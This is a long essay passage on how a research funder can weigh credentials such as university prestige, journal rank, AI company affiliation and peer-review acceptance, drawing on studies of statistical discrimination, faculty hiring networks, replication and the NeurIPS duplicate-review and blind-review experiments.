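The weight γ is the square of the correlation between score and ability. It ranges from 0 for a useless test, where the employer can rely only on the group average, to 1 for a perfect test, where the group average has no effect. In between, the formula pulls each score towards the average of the worker's group, which statisticians call shrinkage.

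Suppose that proposals from the famous university have an average quality of 60 out of 100 and proposals from elsewhere average 50. The funder's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality within each group, so γ is 0.25. She reads one proposal from each group and gives both 70. Her best estimate of quality is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 70 = 62.5 for the famous university's proposal and 55 for the other. She would have to give the other proposal 100 to raise its estimate to 62.5.

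If both averages are right, the funder's estimates will average 60 for the university's proposals and 50 for the rest, so she makes no systematic mistake about either group. But if these two proposals both deserve 70, she has rated one 7.5 points below the other only because of where its author works. Economists call this kind of judgement statistical discrimination. It is accurate on average but unfair to particular people, and it does the most harm to the best people in the lower-rated group.

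Aigner and Cain thought this was sometimes unavoidable. If an employer pays every college graduate the same wage, equal to the average productivity of college graduates, the most able graduates earn too little and the least able too much. Because graduates as a group still get what their work is worth, Aigner and Cain saw no discrimination between graduates and other workers. That may be a reasonable way to judge wages, but it doesn't help the applicant whose proposal deserved 70, who loses the whole grant if the funder can pay for only one.

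The formula depends on accurate group averages. Aigner and Cain assumed that employers would get them right, because a firm that kept overpaying one group would lose money to firms that didn't. Research funders face much less of this pressure. A funder who overrates a famous university doesn't go bankrupt, and she may never learn what the proposals she wrongly rejected would have produced. The theory was originally about pay differences by race and sex, where false beliefs about averages have a long history. Quartz reports that the economist William Spriggs regards the concept of statistical discrimination as an example of racism in economic theory. Whether or not he is right, the claim that group averages differ needs evidence.

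Statistical discrimination can arise even when two groups have the same average, if the panel judges members of one group less reliably. Aigner and Cain mention that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam, predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white students. A research panel may know how to interpret praise from professors its members have worked with, but be unsure how to interpret a letter from an unfamiliar country.

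In Aigner and Cain's wage model, the effects of unequal reliability cancel out across a group. High scorers from the less reliably judged group are paid less than they would be in the other group, low scorers are paid more, and average pay is the same. The effects don't cancel out for a fellowship with a high bar, because low scorers get nothing. Suppose two groups have the same average and spread of quality, but the panel judges one with reliability γ = 0.5 and the other with γ = 0.2. If it admits everyone whose estimated quality is at least one standard deviation of true quality above the mean, it admits 7.9% of the first group and 1.3% of the second. Members of the first group are about six times as likely to get in, even though the panel has no prejudice and makes the best use of its information.

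The remedy in both cases is a better reading. If the funder found a reader for whom γ was 0.8, the two proposals that scored 70 would get estimates of 68 and 66, so the university's name would make a difference of only two points.

### How a good reading displaces a credential

Yudkowsky explained this effect in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons, a listener should believe the geologist more. If both then present full technical arguments that are equally good, with references that check out, the geologist's advantage mostly disappears. But if the listener has already heard a good argument from one speaker and a bad one from the other, learning that the two have equal credentials does little to close the gap in how believable their claims are.

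The reason is the order of causes. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts come to believe the claim because of those arguments. An expert's belief is evidence because it suggests that the arguments exist. Someone who already has the arguments, and can judge them, has no further use for that hint:

P(true | argument and expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

In that case the argument screens off the expert's belief, meaning that the belief adds no information once you have the argument. Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that sometimes runs at night. The pavement is more likely to be slippery at night, because the sprinkler might be on. But once you can see whether the sprinkler is running, knowing the time of day doesn't help you judge whether the pavement is slippery.

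He allowed that in practice the screening is never complete. An expert is more likely to know of unmentioned evidence against the claim, and judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only from decades of work. He would therefore trust E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on probability theory, slightly more than himself on the same statement about probability. But when he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, he relied on the algebra rather than on Jaynes's authority.

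The model of selection can quantify partial screening. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a panel's score has a correlation of 0.25 with the quality of a single paper. Before anyone reads the paper, the estimate of its quality should be 0.25 standard deviations higher if its author's panel score is one standard deviation higher. Now suppose a specialist reads the paper and forms an opinion that has a correlation of 0.9 with its quality, with errors unrelated to the panel's. Given that opinion, the same difference in panel scores should move the estimate by only 0.05. If the funder reads the paper instead, and her opinion has a correlation of 0.2 with its quality, the figure falls only from 0.25 to 0.24.

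So the principle doesn't mean novices can ignore credentials. An argument screens off the speaker's authority only for a listener who can tell a good argument from a bad one. If a mathematician the funder trusts checks the theorem in the second proposal, the fellowship should barely affect whether the funder thinks the theorem is correct. It would still affect somewhat whether she thinks the applicant will finish the project, since a correct proof is only weak evidence of that.

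### Counting the same evidence more than once

Credentials usually come in sequence. Suppose another applicant lists a famous university, then a fellowship, then a job at a well-known laboratory. The fellowship panel saw the university's name on the application, and the laboratory saw both credentials when it made the offer. An outsider reading the list may mistake these for three independent judgments.

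Suppose each credential alone is three times as common among people who do sound work as among people who don't, and the odds of sound work start at 1 to 4. Multiplying by 3 three times gives odds of 27 to 4, or a probability of 87%. This is correct only if the three selectors are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know whether someone does sound work, one selector's decision doesn't help you predict another's. At the other extreme, the fellowship admits everyone from the famous university and nobody else, and the laboratory hires all the fellows and nobody else. The fellowship and the job then add no information beyond the university's name, so the odds are 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%.

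Most real cases lie somewhere in between. The panel probably read a research plan, and the laboratory may have set a practical test. Suppose the funder could see three selectors' scores, each with a correlation of 0.5 with quality, and average them. If only quality made the scores agree, they would correlate at 0.25 with one another, and their average would correlate at 0.71 with quality. If they correlated at 0.7 with one another because each selector was influenced by the previous one, the average would reach only 0.56, so the two extra opinions would raise the correlation with quality by 0.06 instead of 0.21.

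Passing several hurdles is also less impressive when they rely on shared evidence. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* describes a case in which half the applicants pass each of two tests. If the results were unrelated, a quarter of the applicants would pass both, but the tests have a correlation of 0.3, so 30% do. The tests have correlations of 0.40 and 0.35 with job performance, which on its own would make them correlate at only 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14 with each other. The rest of the correlation comes from something the tests share that is unrelated to job performance.

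A funder who gives credit for a university's name when the fellowship panel has already done so can make the wrong choice. Suppose the panel marks applications out of ten and adds a point for a famous university. If the name deserves exactly one point, two applicants with the same total are equally promising, and the funder shouldn't add anything more for the name. If it deserves less, the applicant from the obscure university is more promising, having earned the same total without the extra point. In practice the funder knows only that both applicants were selected, not what their totals were, so the name may still be weak evidence of who scored well above the cutoff.

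So for each item on the list, she should ask what that selector looked at that the earlier ones had not. A job offer after a six-month trial adds new evidence, while an offer based on a CV mostly repeats what the CV already shows. Because the university comes first, any mistake about what its name is worth can also affect the fellowship and the job.

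## Institutional prestige and what it tracks

One group of researchers used hiring to measure the prestige of universities without relying on their own impressions. A department that appoints a professor is also judging the department that trained them, and the group combined thousands of these judgements into a ranking.

### Ranking universities by who hires their graduates

Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore (2015), in *Systematic inequality and hierarchy in faculty hiring networks*, ranked universities in computer science, business and history using hand-collected records of where 19,000 professors had earned their doctorates and where they now worked. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, used the same ranking. They explain that the best ranking is the one in which the fewest professors work at a department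 ranked above the one that trained them.

Suppose department A has placed four graduates at B and two at C, B has placed three at C and one at A, and C has placed one at B. If the departments are ranked A, B, C, only two of the eleven graduates were hired by a department ranked above their own. Every other ranking has at least four such upward hires, so A comes first. With hundreds of departments, many rankings tie for the fewest upward hires, and a department's prestige is its average position across them.

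CU Connections' *Clauset study*, an account published by Clauset's university, reports that a quarter of the universities studied had trained 71% to 86% of the professors, depending on the field. In computer science, 18 of 205 departments had trained half of the professors, and only 12% of professors worked at a more prestigious department than the one where they trained.

*Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended this work to 295,089 professors in 107 fields. The researchers used a related method, which counts a department as prestigious if other prestigious departments hire its graduates. One fifth of universities had trained 80% of the professors with American doctorates, and five universities had trained one in eight. Depending on the field, between 5% and 23% of professors worked somewhere more prestigious than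 where they trained. Some hierarchy would appear by chance, because large universities produce more graduates. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the hires 1,000 times while keeping each university's number of hires and placements the same. The real hierarchy was significantly steeper than the shuffled ones in 94 of the 107 fields.

A steep hierarchy doesn't show whether the top departments train better researchers. According to CU Connections, the top ten universities in each field produced between 1.6 and 3 times as many professors as the next ten, and Clauset thought the difference in quality was much smaller. But small differences in quality can produce large differences in hiring when jobs are scarce. Suppose two groups of universities have equal numbers of graduates, but the average quality of one group's graduates is half a standard deviation higher. If only people at least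 two standard deviations above the weaker group's average get jobs, 6.7% of the stronger group and 2.3% of the weaker group will be hired. The stronger group then supplies almost three times as many professors, even though the hiring committees make no mistakes and ignore the universities' names.

A steep hierarchy can also arise without any difference in quality. *The Dynamics of Faculty Hiring Networks* (2021) describes simulations in which past hiring reinforces prestige. In the version that best reproduced the inequalities in real hiring, each university's chance of supplying a new professor was proportional to the number of earlier hires it had supplied, and this advantage kept the prestigious universities in their positions.

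Hiring committees seem to consider both departmental prestige and candidates' publication records. Way, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks*, found that the relative prestige of the doctoral and hiring departments and the candidate's own publications most directly affected who was hired where. The ranking therefore combines many expert judgements, as Clauset said, but the experts could see one another's earlier choices, so their judgements aren't conditionally independent.

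Prestige also carries over from one subject to another. Wapman and colleagues compared universities' ranks in every pair of fields and found a correlation above 0.7 in nearly half the pairs. This could be because rich universities can support many good departments, or because a university's fame in one subject helps it recruit in others. The funder can guess a university's standing in AI from its general fame, but she can't tell from the correlation whether its AI department earned that standing.

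### Separating training from workplace

Professors at prestigious universities publish more, which could be due to their training, their present workplace or their talent. In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these causes using the careers of 2,453 computer scientists in the United States and Canada. They matched pairs of people on age, gender, subfield and postdoctoral training, and compared them over their first five years as professors. In some pairs, both worked at similarly prestigious departments, but one had trained at a more prestigious place. In others, both had similar training and publication records, but one had taken a job at a more prestigious department.

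| How the pair differed | Average difference in papers | Pairs in which the person with the more prestigious place published more | Average difference in citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Not significant | 52.1% | 301 |
| Workplace | 5.1 | 57.4% | 344 |

The prestige of researchers' workplaces predicted how much they published, while the prestige of both their workplaces and the places they trained predicted how often others cited them. The middle column matters most for judging an individual. If you guessed that the person at the more prestigious department would publish more than a similarly trained peer, you would be right 57% of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss.

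Way and colleagues then asked why the workplace mattered. Recruits to a department ten places higher in the ranking had published only 0.28 more papers over the five years before they arrived, so prestigious departments weren't simply picking productive people. Nor were they raising their output by getting rid of unproductive people, since they didn't lose more of their junior professors than other departments. New professors generally didn't move towards their colleagues' rate of publication, which suggests that departmental expectations weren't driving them either. The researchers concluded, largely by elimination, that prestigious departments make it easier to produce papers.

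They acknowledged that hiring committees may notice something in a letter or an interview that their data don't include. The comparison of training has another problem, because everyone in it had already become a professor. If committees favour famous doctorates, someone from an obscure university needs other strengths to get the same job. Two colleagues may then publish equally, even if the typical graduates of their universities differ a lot. This is range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when researchers observe only people who did well enough to be selected. The result therefore doesn't show that training is irrelevant among everyone who might apply to the funder. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) also links productivity to the current department, but reports that graduates of elite departments started their careers with more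 publications.

In *Do Elite Universities Overpay Their Faculty?*, the economists Garro-Marín, Kahn and Lang put more weight on selection, arguing that elite universities pay more because they hire the most valued faculty. They also found that professors are as likely to move to a more prestigious university as to a less prestigious one, and suggest that this is partly because other universities can see how productive a professor is. This is compatible with what Way and colleagues found about new professors. A hiring committee has little evidence about someone straight out of training, but ten years later it can read their papers. A university's name may therefore be better evidence about a senior professor it recruited from elsewhere than about a new one.

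### Why elite universities publish more

In *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) studied 78,802 professors in 25 disciplines to find out what makes elite departments more productive. Professors at the most prestigious universities published about twice as many papers a year as those at the least prestigious. The team then separated the papers that professors wrote with members of their own research groups, such as doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, from their other papers.

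In 12 of the 25 disciplines, professors usually publish with their research groups. These professors averaged 1.92 papers a year, compared with 1.05 in the other 13 disciplines. Without the papers co-authored by group members, the averages were 0.74 and 0.78, so the difference came from the groups. In the same 12 disciplines, the most prestigious tenth of universities had 4.2 times as many funded junior researchers per professor as the least prestigious tenth. Junior researchers at prestigious universities published hardly any more than those elsewhere.

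The researchers also followed professors who changed universities. Three to four years after moving, those who went to universities with more funded junior researchers had, on average, 0.9 more group members than similar professors who went to universities with fewer. This supports the idea that a university's resources determine group size, although the comparison didn't measure whether the movers' papers improved.

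Larger groups don't fully explain why professors at more prestigious institutions publish more. With each step up a tenth of the prestige ranking, professors published 0.06 more papers a year with their groups and 0.04 more without them, or 0.54 and 0.36 more from the bottom tenth to the top. About two-fifths of the increase therefore came from papers without group members. Zhang and colleagues call that part of the increase modest. Better ideas, lighter teaching or more helpful colleagues could explain it.

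Prestige can therefore predict how much researchers produce without predicting how good their judgement is or how sound their results are. Suppose half of all papers are sound wherever they come from, and that a professor at a prestigious university has a large group and publishes six papers a year, while a professor elsewhere has a small group and publishes three. The first produces twice as many sound papers and will look more successful to anyone who counts discoveries. But a paper by either professor has a 50% chance of being sound, so the university's name is no evidence of whether a given paper is sound (its likelihood ratio is 1). This fits Wu, Yang and Uzzi's estimates for psychology, in which the prestige of an author's university made no difference to a paper's chance of replicating.

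The funder still has a reason to care about the size of the group, because a well-staffed laboratory is more likely to finish her first applicant's detection tool. But she can ask how many people will work on it, and once she knows, the university's name adds little. If her grant would pay for those people, she could also give an applicant at an obscure university much of the same advantage. Otherwise she may be rewarding a university for staff that earlier grants paid for, a form of the Matthew effect, the tendency of recognition to bring further recognition.

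### Journal rank and reliability

A journal's name should be a better proxy than a university's, because the journal's reviewers have read the paper. Brembs (2018), in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, reviewed evidence on whether papers in higher-ranking journals use sounder methods. He ranked journals by impact factor, which agrees well with scientists' own rankings.

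| What researchers examined | Papers in higher-ranking journals |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of molecular models in crystallography | Worse than average in five leading journals |
| 81 studies of genes and psychiatric traits | Smaller samples and more exaggerated effects |
| Statistical power in neuroscience (the chance of detecting a real effect) | No difference |
| Statistical power in cognitive neuroscience and psychology | Lower |
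| Animal experiments that reported random assignment | Fewer |
| Animal experiments that reported blind assessment | No difference |
| Errors that changed whether a psychology or neuroscience result was significant | More |
| Criteria for evidence-based medicine | Better in two studies, no clear difference in two |
| Duplicated images in biomedical papers | Fewer |

Brembs's most cautious conclusion was that the reliability of a result doesn't depend on where it appears. He also thought reliability might fall as prestige rises. He wrote that no study showed the highest-ranking journals publishing the soundest experiments. That claim is too strong for his own evidence, since the image study and two of the medical studies favour higher-ranking journals on at least one measure. Most of the studies examined methods rather than whether the results were true. Attempts to replicate papers covered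 too few journals for a firm comparison, though the top journals didn't stand out.

The most prestigious journals have especially high retraction rates. This looks like more direct evidence, but more people read prominent papers, so someone is more likely to find the errors. Brembs doubted that this explained much. If readership were the cause, he argued, journal rank should predict citations even better than it predicts retractions, but it predicts citations much less well. This isn't a convincing test, because people can cite a paper without checking it, while a retraction usually requires someone to look for a problem. Brembs also set retractions aside because they cover only about 0.05% of the literature. The comparisons in the table all use unretracted papers, so they depend much less on how many people had read each one.

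If many capable people have tried for several years to find a mistake in a prominent paper and failed, a novice has more reason to trust it than when it appeared. A new paper in the same journal hasn't had that extra scrutiny.

*Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* tested 18 articles in one of the most prestigious journals. In 15 of them, the reported experiments had less than a 10% chance of succeeding as consistently as they did, which suggests that the authors left out failures or analysed the data selectively. The paper reports no comparison with less prestigious journals, so the problem may be common throughout psychology.

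A prestigious journal could publish less reliable results than other journals even if its authors were just as careful, because it looks for surprising claims, which are less likely to be true. Suppose studies detect 80% of real effects and wrongly report an effect in 5% of the cases where there is none. If half of the claims that researchers test are true, 94% of the positive results will be correct. If only a tenth are true, the figure falls to 64%, even though the studies are equally good. *Deep impact* describes a pattern that fits this explanation, in which a leading journal publishes a striking effect and lower-ranking journals later publish replications that find a weaker effect or none. The funder can take a famous journal's name as a sign that the editors found a result important, but not as a sign that the result is right.

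### How ideas from prestigious departments spread

Prestige can also affect which ideas a novice hears about. Morgan and colleagues studied how five research topics spread among computer science departments. In 88 of 241 cases, or 37%, a department took up a topic by hiring someone who already worked on it. Most of these hires moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one. Hiring explained more of the spread than chance would predict for four of the topics, but not for deep learning, the method behind most modern AI.

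The researchers then simulated ideas spreading through the hiring network. Each department that adopted an idea could pass it to the departments that had hired its graduates, with a probability p that stood for the idea's quality. Ideas with the same p spread further when they started at prestigious departments. The advantage was greatest for weak ideas, because strong ones usually spread widely from anywhere except the least prestigious departments. To compare starting points, the researchers fitted a formula for an idea's effective probability of spreading:

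p* = −p / log(1 − d)

Here d is 0.1 for the most prestigious tenth of departments, 0.2 for the next tenth, and so on. Ideas with the same p* spread about equally far. By this formula, an idea from the fifth tenth needs a p about 6.6 times as high as one from the top tenth to spread about as far. If the idea from the top tenth has a 5% chance of passing along each link, the other needs a 33% chance.

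The simulation assumes that the ideas are equal in quality, since nobody measured the quality of real ideas. A catchy mistake could also have a high p. The model also partly builds in the advantage of prestigious departments, because a department ranks highly by placing its graduates widely, and its ideas spread through those placements. When Morgan and colleagues added a chance for ideas to reach unconnected departments by other means, such as conferences, the most prestigious departments kept a strong advantage.

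If the funder keeps hearing about an idea from a famous department, some of that attention may be due to where the idea started. An idea from an obscure department had to overcome a disadvantage to reach her, so hearing about it is slightly better evidence of its quality.

### Laboratory names in AI research

In AI, the most prestigious affiliation may be a company. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI companies and nonprofits have taken over much of the safety research that universities might once have done. Transformer is a news publication whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a large funder of AI safety. According to the article, training one of the most capable models in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also keep their best models closed to outsiders.

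A company's name can therefore be evidence of access to models and computing power. The funder's first applicant has to observe a model's internal activity to build the detection tool, and outsiders can't do that with a closed model. If a researcher at the company that built the model proposed the same tool, the funder would have good reason to think the experiment was possible, but much less reason to think the researcher would interpret it correctly. The second applicant's proof needs no access to a model, so a company affiliation would add almost no evidence that the work was feasible. Even for the first proposal, the funder should ask what the researcher has access to, because some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics.

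Companies also decide what their researchers may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers there, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than rigour. A former researcher said it was much easier to publish claims about how good AI would be than about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts of one company, but they point to a problem that a reader can't detect in any single paper. If a company's researchers find equal numbers of reassuring and worrying results, and it publishes 90% of the reassuring ones and 45% of the worrying ones, outsiders will see twice as many reassuring results, even if every published paper is sound.

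A laboratory's choice of topic may influence the rest of the field. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has criticised the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. He attributes the surge to the views of the AI company Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers associated with them. If he is right, the interest spread much as ideas do in Morgan and colleagues' simulation, but the topic could also have become popular because it was promising. Google DeepMind, another leading laboratory, has since pulled back from some of its own interpretability work.

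The people who judge this work often know one another. Transformer reports that researchers at companies and nonprofits share funders, former employers and friends, especially around San Francisco. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Hiring a friend saves time, and he may know the friend's abilities well. But a funder who sees a company job and a nonprofit's approval on the same CV can't assume the two judgements were independent.

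The studies of universities and journals can't show whether the leading AI companies do sounder research, because Way and colleagues studied only professors and most of Brembs's evidence came from biomedicine and psychology. Replication is also a weaker safeguard when models are closed. Many scientists can try to repeat a surprising result from a famous journal, but few people outside a company can repeat an experiment on a model they can't examine. If the first applicant's tool came from such a company, the funder would learn more from an outside team's test of it on an openly available model than from the company's name.

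## Peer review: how consistent it is and how far names sway it

An acceptance means that a few specialists read the paper and thought it good enough. It is most useful to the funder if other specialists would have reached the same verdict and the reviewers judged the paper rather than its authors. Researchers have tested both conditions in experiments, several of them at computer science conferences, which count for at least as much as journals in that field.

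### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 the programme chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees judge each one. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that 166 papers completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 of them and both rejected 101, so they disagreed about the other 43.

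The 2021 chairs repeated the test with 882 papers, after submissions had grown more than fivefold. They didn't tell the reviewers about the duplicates or show them the authors' names. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found nearly the same results as in 2014, although many researchers had complained that reviewing had become noisier as the conference grew.

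| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from a lottery | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did about a third better than a lottery with the same acceptance rate. In 2021, a paper that one committee had accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper the first had rejected. Acceptance was therefore evidence of what another committee would think, but about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the chairs had started again with different reviewers. The 2014 sample was small, and Cortes and Lawrence estimated that between 38% and a little over 60% of accepted papers would get in again.

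Afterwards, the 2021 chairs showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had split. The members called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement in 48% of their answers, stood by the original decision in 45%, and conceded that the other committee had been right in 7%. Some splits arose because one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other missed. So if the funder's second applicant tells her that a theorem has passed peer review, its proof may still be incorrect.

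### From agreement to accuracy

Cortes and Lawrence wanted to know where the disagreement came from. They had about 6,000 individual scores, and they split each one into three parts:

score = paper's quality + reviewer's leniency + reviewer's own opinion

"Quality" here means what a paper's reviewers agreed on. It had a variance of 1.28, compared with 0.24 for reviewer leniency and 1.27 for individual opinion. The chairs could correct for leniency, since a harsh reviewer is harsh on every paper. About half of the remaining variation was opinion that a paper's other reviewers didn't share. Adding reviewers averages out some of this difference in opinion, though each extra reviewer helps less than the last.

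Better reviewers might still disagree. Beygelzimer and colleagues also surveyed authors, and found that people who had written several papers together disagreed about a third of the time on which was better. They had presumably all read the papers carefully, but one may have preferred the more original paper and another the more rigorous one.

The NeurIPS results also help estimate r, the correlation between a panel's score and true quality, which the earlier model of selection had to assume. If nothing except quality makes two committees agree, the correlation between their scores equals r × r. The committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021, so r would be about 0.75. In the bell-curve model, a conference with that r and an acceptance rate of 23% would fill 62% of its places with papers from the true best 23%. It would accept 62% of those papers and 11% of the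 rest, so acceptance would have a likelihood ratio between 5 and 6, about the same as the letter of support in the first example.

That is probably too generous, because committees can also agree for bad reasons. Cortes and Lawrence imagine a conference that accepts papers for their long reference lists. Its committees would agree perfectly, but that wouldn't make the conference any better. If reviewers share a taste for fashionable topics or difficult mathematics, their scores will correlate more strongly than their accuracy justifies, and r will be below 0.75.

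### Weak papers and strong ones

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, the reviewers' quality scores had a correlation of 0.05 with citations, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, for which the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

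Part of this contrast comes from range restriction, because accepted papers all have high scores. In the bell-curve model, the narrower range alone would reduce a correlation of 0.22 to about 0.15. The observed 0.05 is lower still, so the conclusion probably holds, but the gap in the reviewers' ability is smaller than the two figures suggest. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a paper is sound, so a reviewer who marked down a popular but careless paper would look like a bad judge in this test.

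Two other scores predicted the citations of accepted papers better than the quality score did. One was a yes-or-no judgement of whether the paper might have a major impact (0.16), and the other was the reviewer's confidence in their own review (0.25). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and that clear papers attract more citations.

The 2021 data contain a more direct test of whether reviewers can rank good papers. NeurIPS gives a few accepted papers a talk or a "spotlight". One committee chose 29 papers for this and the other chose 25, with only three in common. In the bell-curve model, two committees this consistent would have had six or seven in common, so three is low, though it could be chance. In 26 of these 54 selections (48%), the other committee rejected the paper, compared with 51% for ordinary accepted papers, so readers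 could learn almost nothing from a spotlight beyond the fact that the paper had been accepted.

Grant reviewers have the same task as the funder, judging work that nobody has done yet. They don't seem to do it more consistently. Researchers measure their agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if reviewers' scores differ only because the proposals differ and 0 if the proposals make no difference. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values between 0.18 and 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and between 0.38 and 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. In *Why do reviewers disagree*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) looked for explanations in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, including the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another. Most of the effects they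 found were small.

At least one paper, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, does report very high agreement among the experts who rated proposals for a European Union fellowship scheme. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. If nearly every proposal is good, though, reviewers can give nearly identical scores and still disagree about which are best.

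*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether to fund the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time on the top-scoring ones. People often cite figures like these as evidence that reviewers are better at spotting weak work, but most of the difference would appear even if reviewers were equally good at spotting strong work. When few applications clear the bar, two reviewers who decide at random will usually agree to reject and seldom agree to accept. The NeurIPS committees agreed on 85% of rejections and 49% of acceptances, compared with 77% and 23% expected from a lottery. In both cases, they disagreed about a third less often than a lottery would. The grant reviewers' scores were actually further apart for the poorer applications.

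Evidence about later results is more useful. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse than average led to 15% fewer citations, but a reanalysis found that nearly all of this difference came from the top 2% of scores. When two grants from the best-scoring fifth of applications differed in success, the more successful one had the better score only 54% of the time. Many funders set their cutoff between the top 10% and the top 20%, so they often choose among applications that the scores barely distinguish. The top 2% might have done well because reviewers can recognise outstanding proposals, or because they recognise famous applicants who would have drawn many citations anyway.

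Peer review seems to separate weak work from the rest better than it ranks good work, although the difference is smaller than the raw agreement figures suggest. The funder can reasonably take a NeurIPS acceptance as a sign that a paper has no flaw obvious to most specialists, but she shouldn't prefer an applicant with three acceptances to one with two on that basis alone. Cortes and Lawrence found that 427 of the 1,264 rejected papers later appeared in other publications, many of them leading ones, so eventual publication in a good venue is weaker evidence than acceptance at the first attempt.

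### When reviewers can see the names

The 2021 committees disagreed this much without being officially told who the authors were. Many journals and conferences use single-blind review, in which reviewers see the authors' names, and a name can determine the outcome of a close case.

In the most notorious test, Peters and Ceci (1982) resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them. They had the authors' permission, but replaced their names with invented ones at obscure institutions such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, a preprint by Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin, reports that the journals noticed three of the resubmissions, reviewed the other nine and rejected eight of those, often for serious flaws in method.

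Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any papers under prestigious names for comparison, so inconsistent reviewing could have caused some of the rejections. If every paper had a 50% chance of a second acceptance, as at NeurIPS, at least eight of the nine would be rejected only 2% of the time. If the chance were 30%, that would happen about 20% of the time. Nine papers are too few to separate bias from ordinary inconsistency.

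Rebecca Blank ran a much larger experiment. Between 1987 and 1989, the *American Economic Review* randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to single-blind review or to double-blind review, which hides authors' names from the reviewers. Reviewers were more critical of the blinded papers, and the journal accepted fewer of them. Blinding made little difference to authors at the top universities, or to those at colleges and low-ranked universities. The authors who lost acceptances worked at universities just below the top, or outside academia. Prestige bias alone doesn't explain this pattern, because it should have made authors at the top universities lose most from blinding.

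Other researchers sometimes misreport this result. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, apparently Blank's, as showing that blinding reduced acceptances for authors from top-ranked institutions. It is unclear why the near-top group lost acceptances when the top group did not. Referees may have recognised the most famous economists' papers without a name on them, or those papers may have been good enough to be accepted without one. Blank studied one journal in the 1980s, and a pattern that appears in only some subgroups may be partly chance.

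The journal adopted double-blind review, and its editor thought Blank's findings had motivated the board to do so, according to Laband in *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency*. The American Economic Association abandoned the policy in July 2011, explaining that referees could identify authors with a search engine and that blinding added administrative costs. Crooked Timber's *Should the American Economic Review drop double anonymous review* (2011) reproduces the association's statement.

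### The web search experiment

*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining that accepted 15.6% of submissions. Two of the three researchers chaired the conference's programme. The team randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. The researchers used the blind reviewers' ratings as a measure of a paper's quality, then tested whether the names helped predict the other reviewers' verdicts beyond that measure.

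| Feature of the paper | Odds of a positive review multiplied by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Author at a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook) | 2.10 | 1.3 to 3.4 |
| Famous author | 1.63 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Author at one of the top 50 universities | 1.58 | 1.1 to 2.3 |

In their model, an average paper with none of these features had about a 14% chance of a positive review from a reviewer who could see the names. The same paper from a top company had a 25% chance. The company's name helped as much as a 0.92 standard deviation improvement in the blind reviewers' ratings.

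Before the conference assigned papers, reviewers could bid for the ones they wanted, and names affected these bids too. Reviewers who saw names bid for about a fifth fewer papers and favoured those from top companies and universities. A reviewer who saw names may therefore have been assigned a paper because she already liked the author's work. Tomkins and colleagues warn that this makes their result harder to interpret, and *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have criticised the experiment's design and methods.

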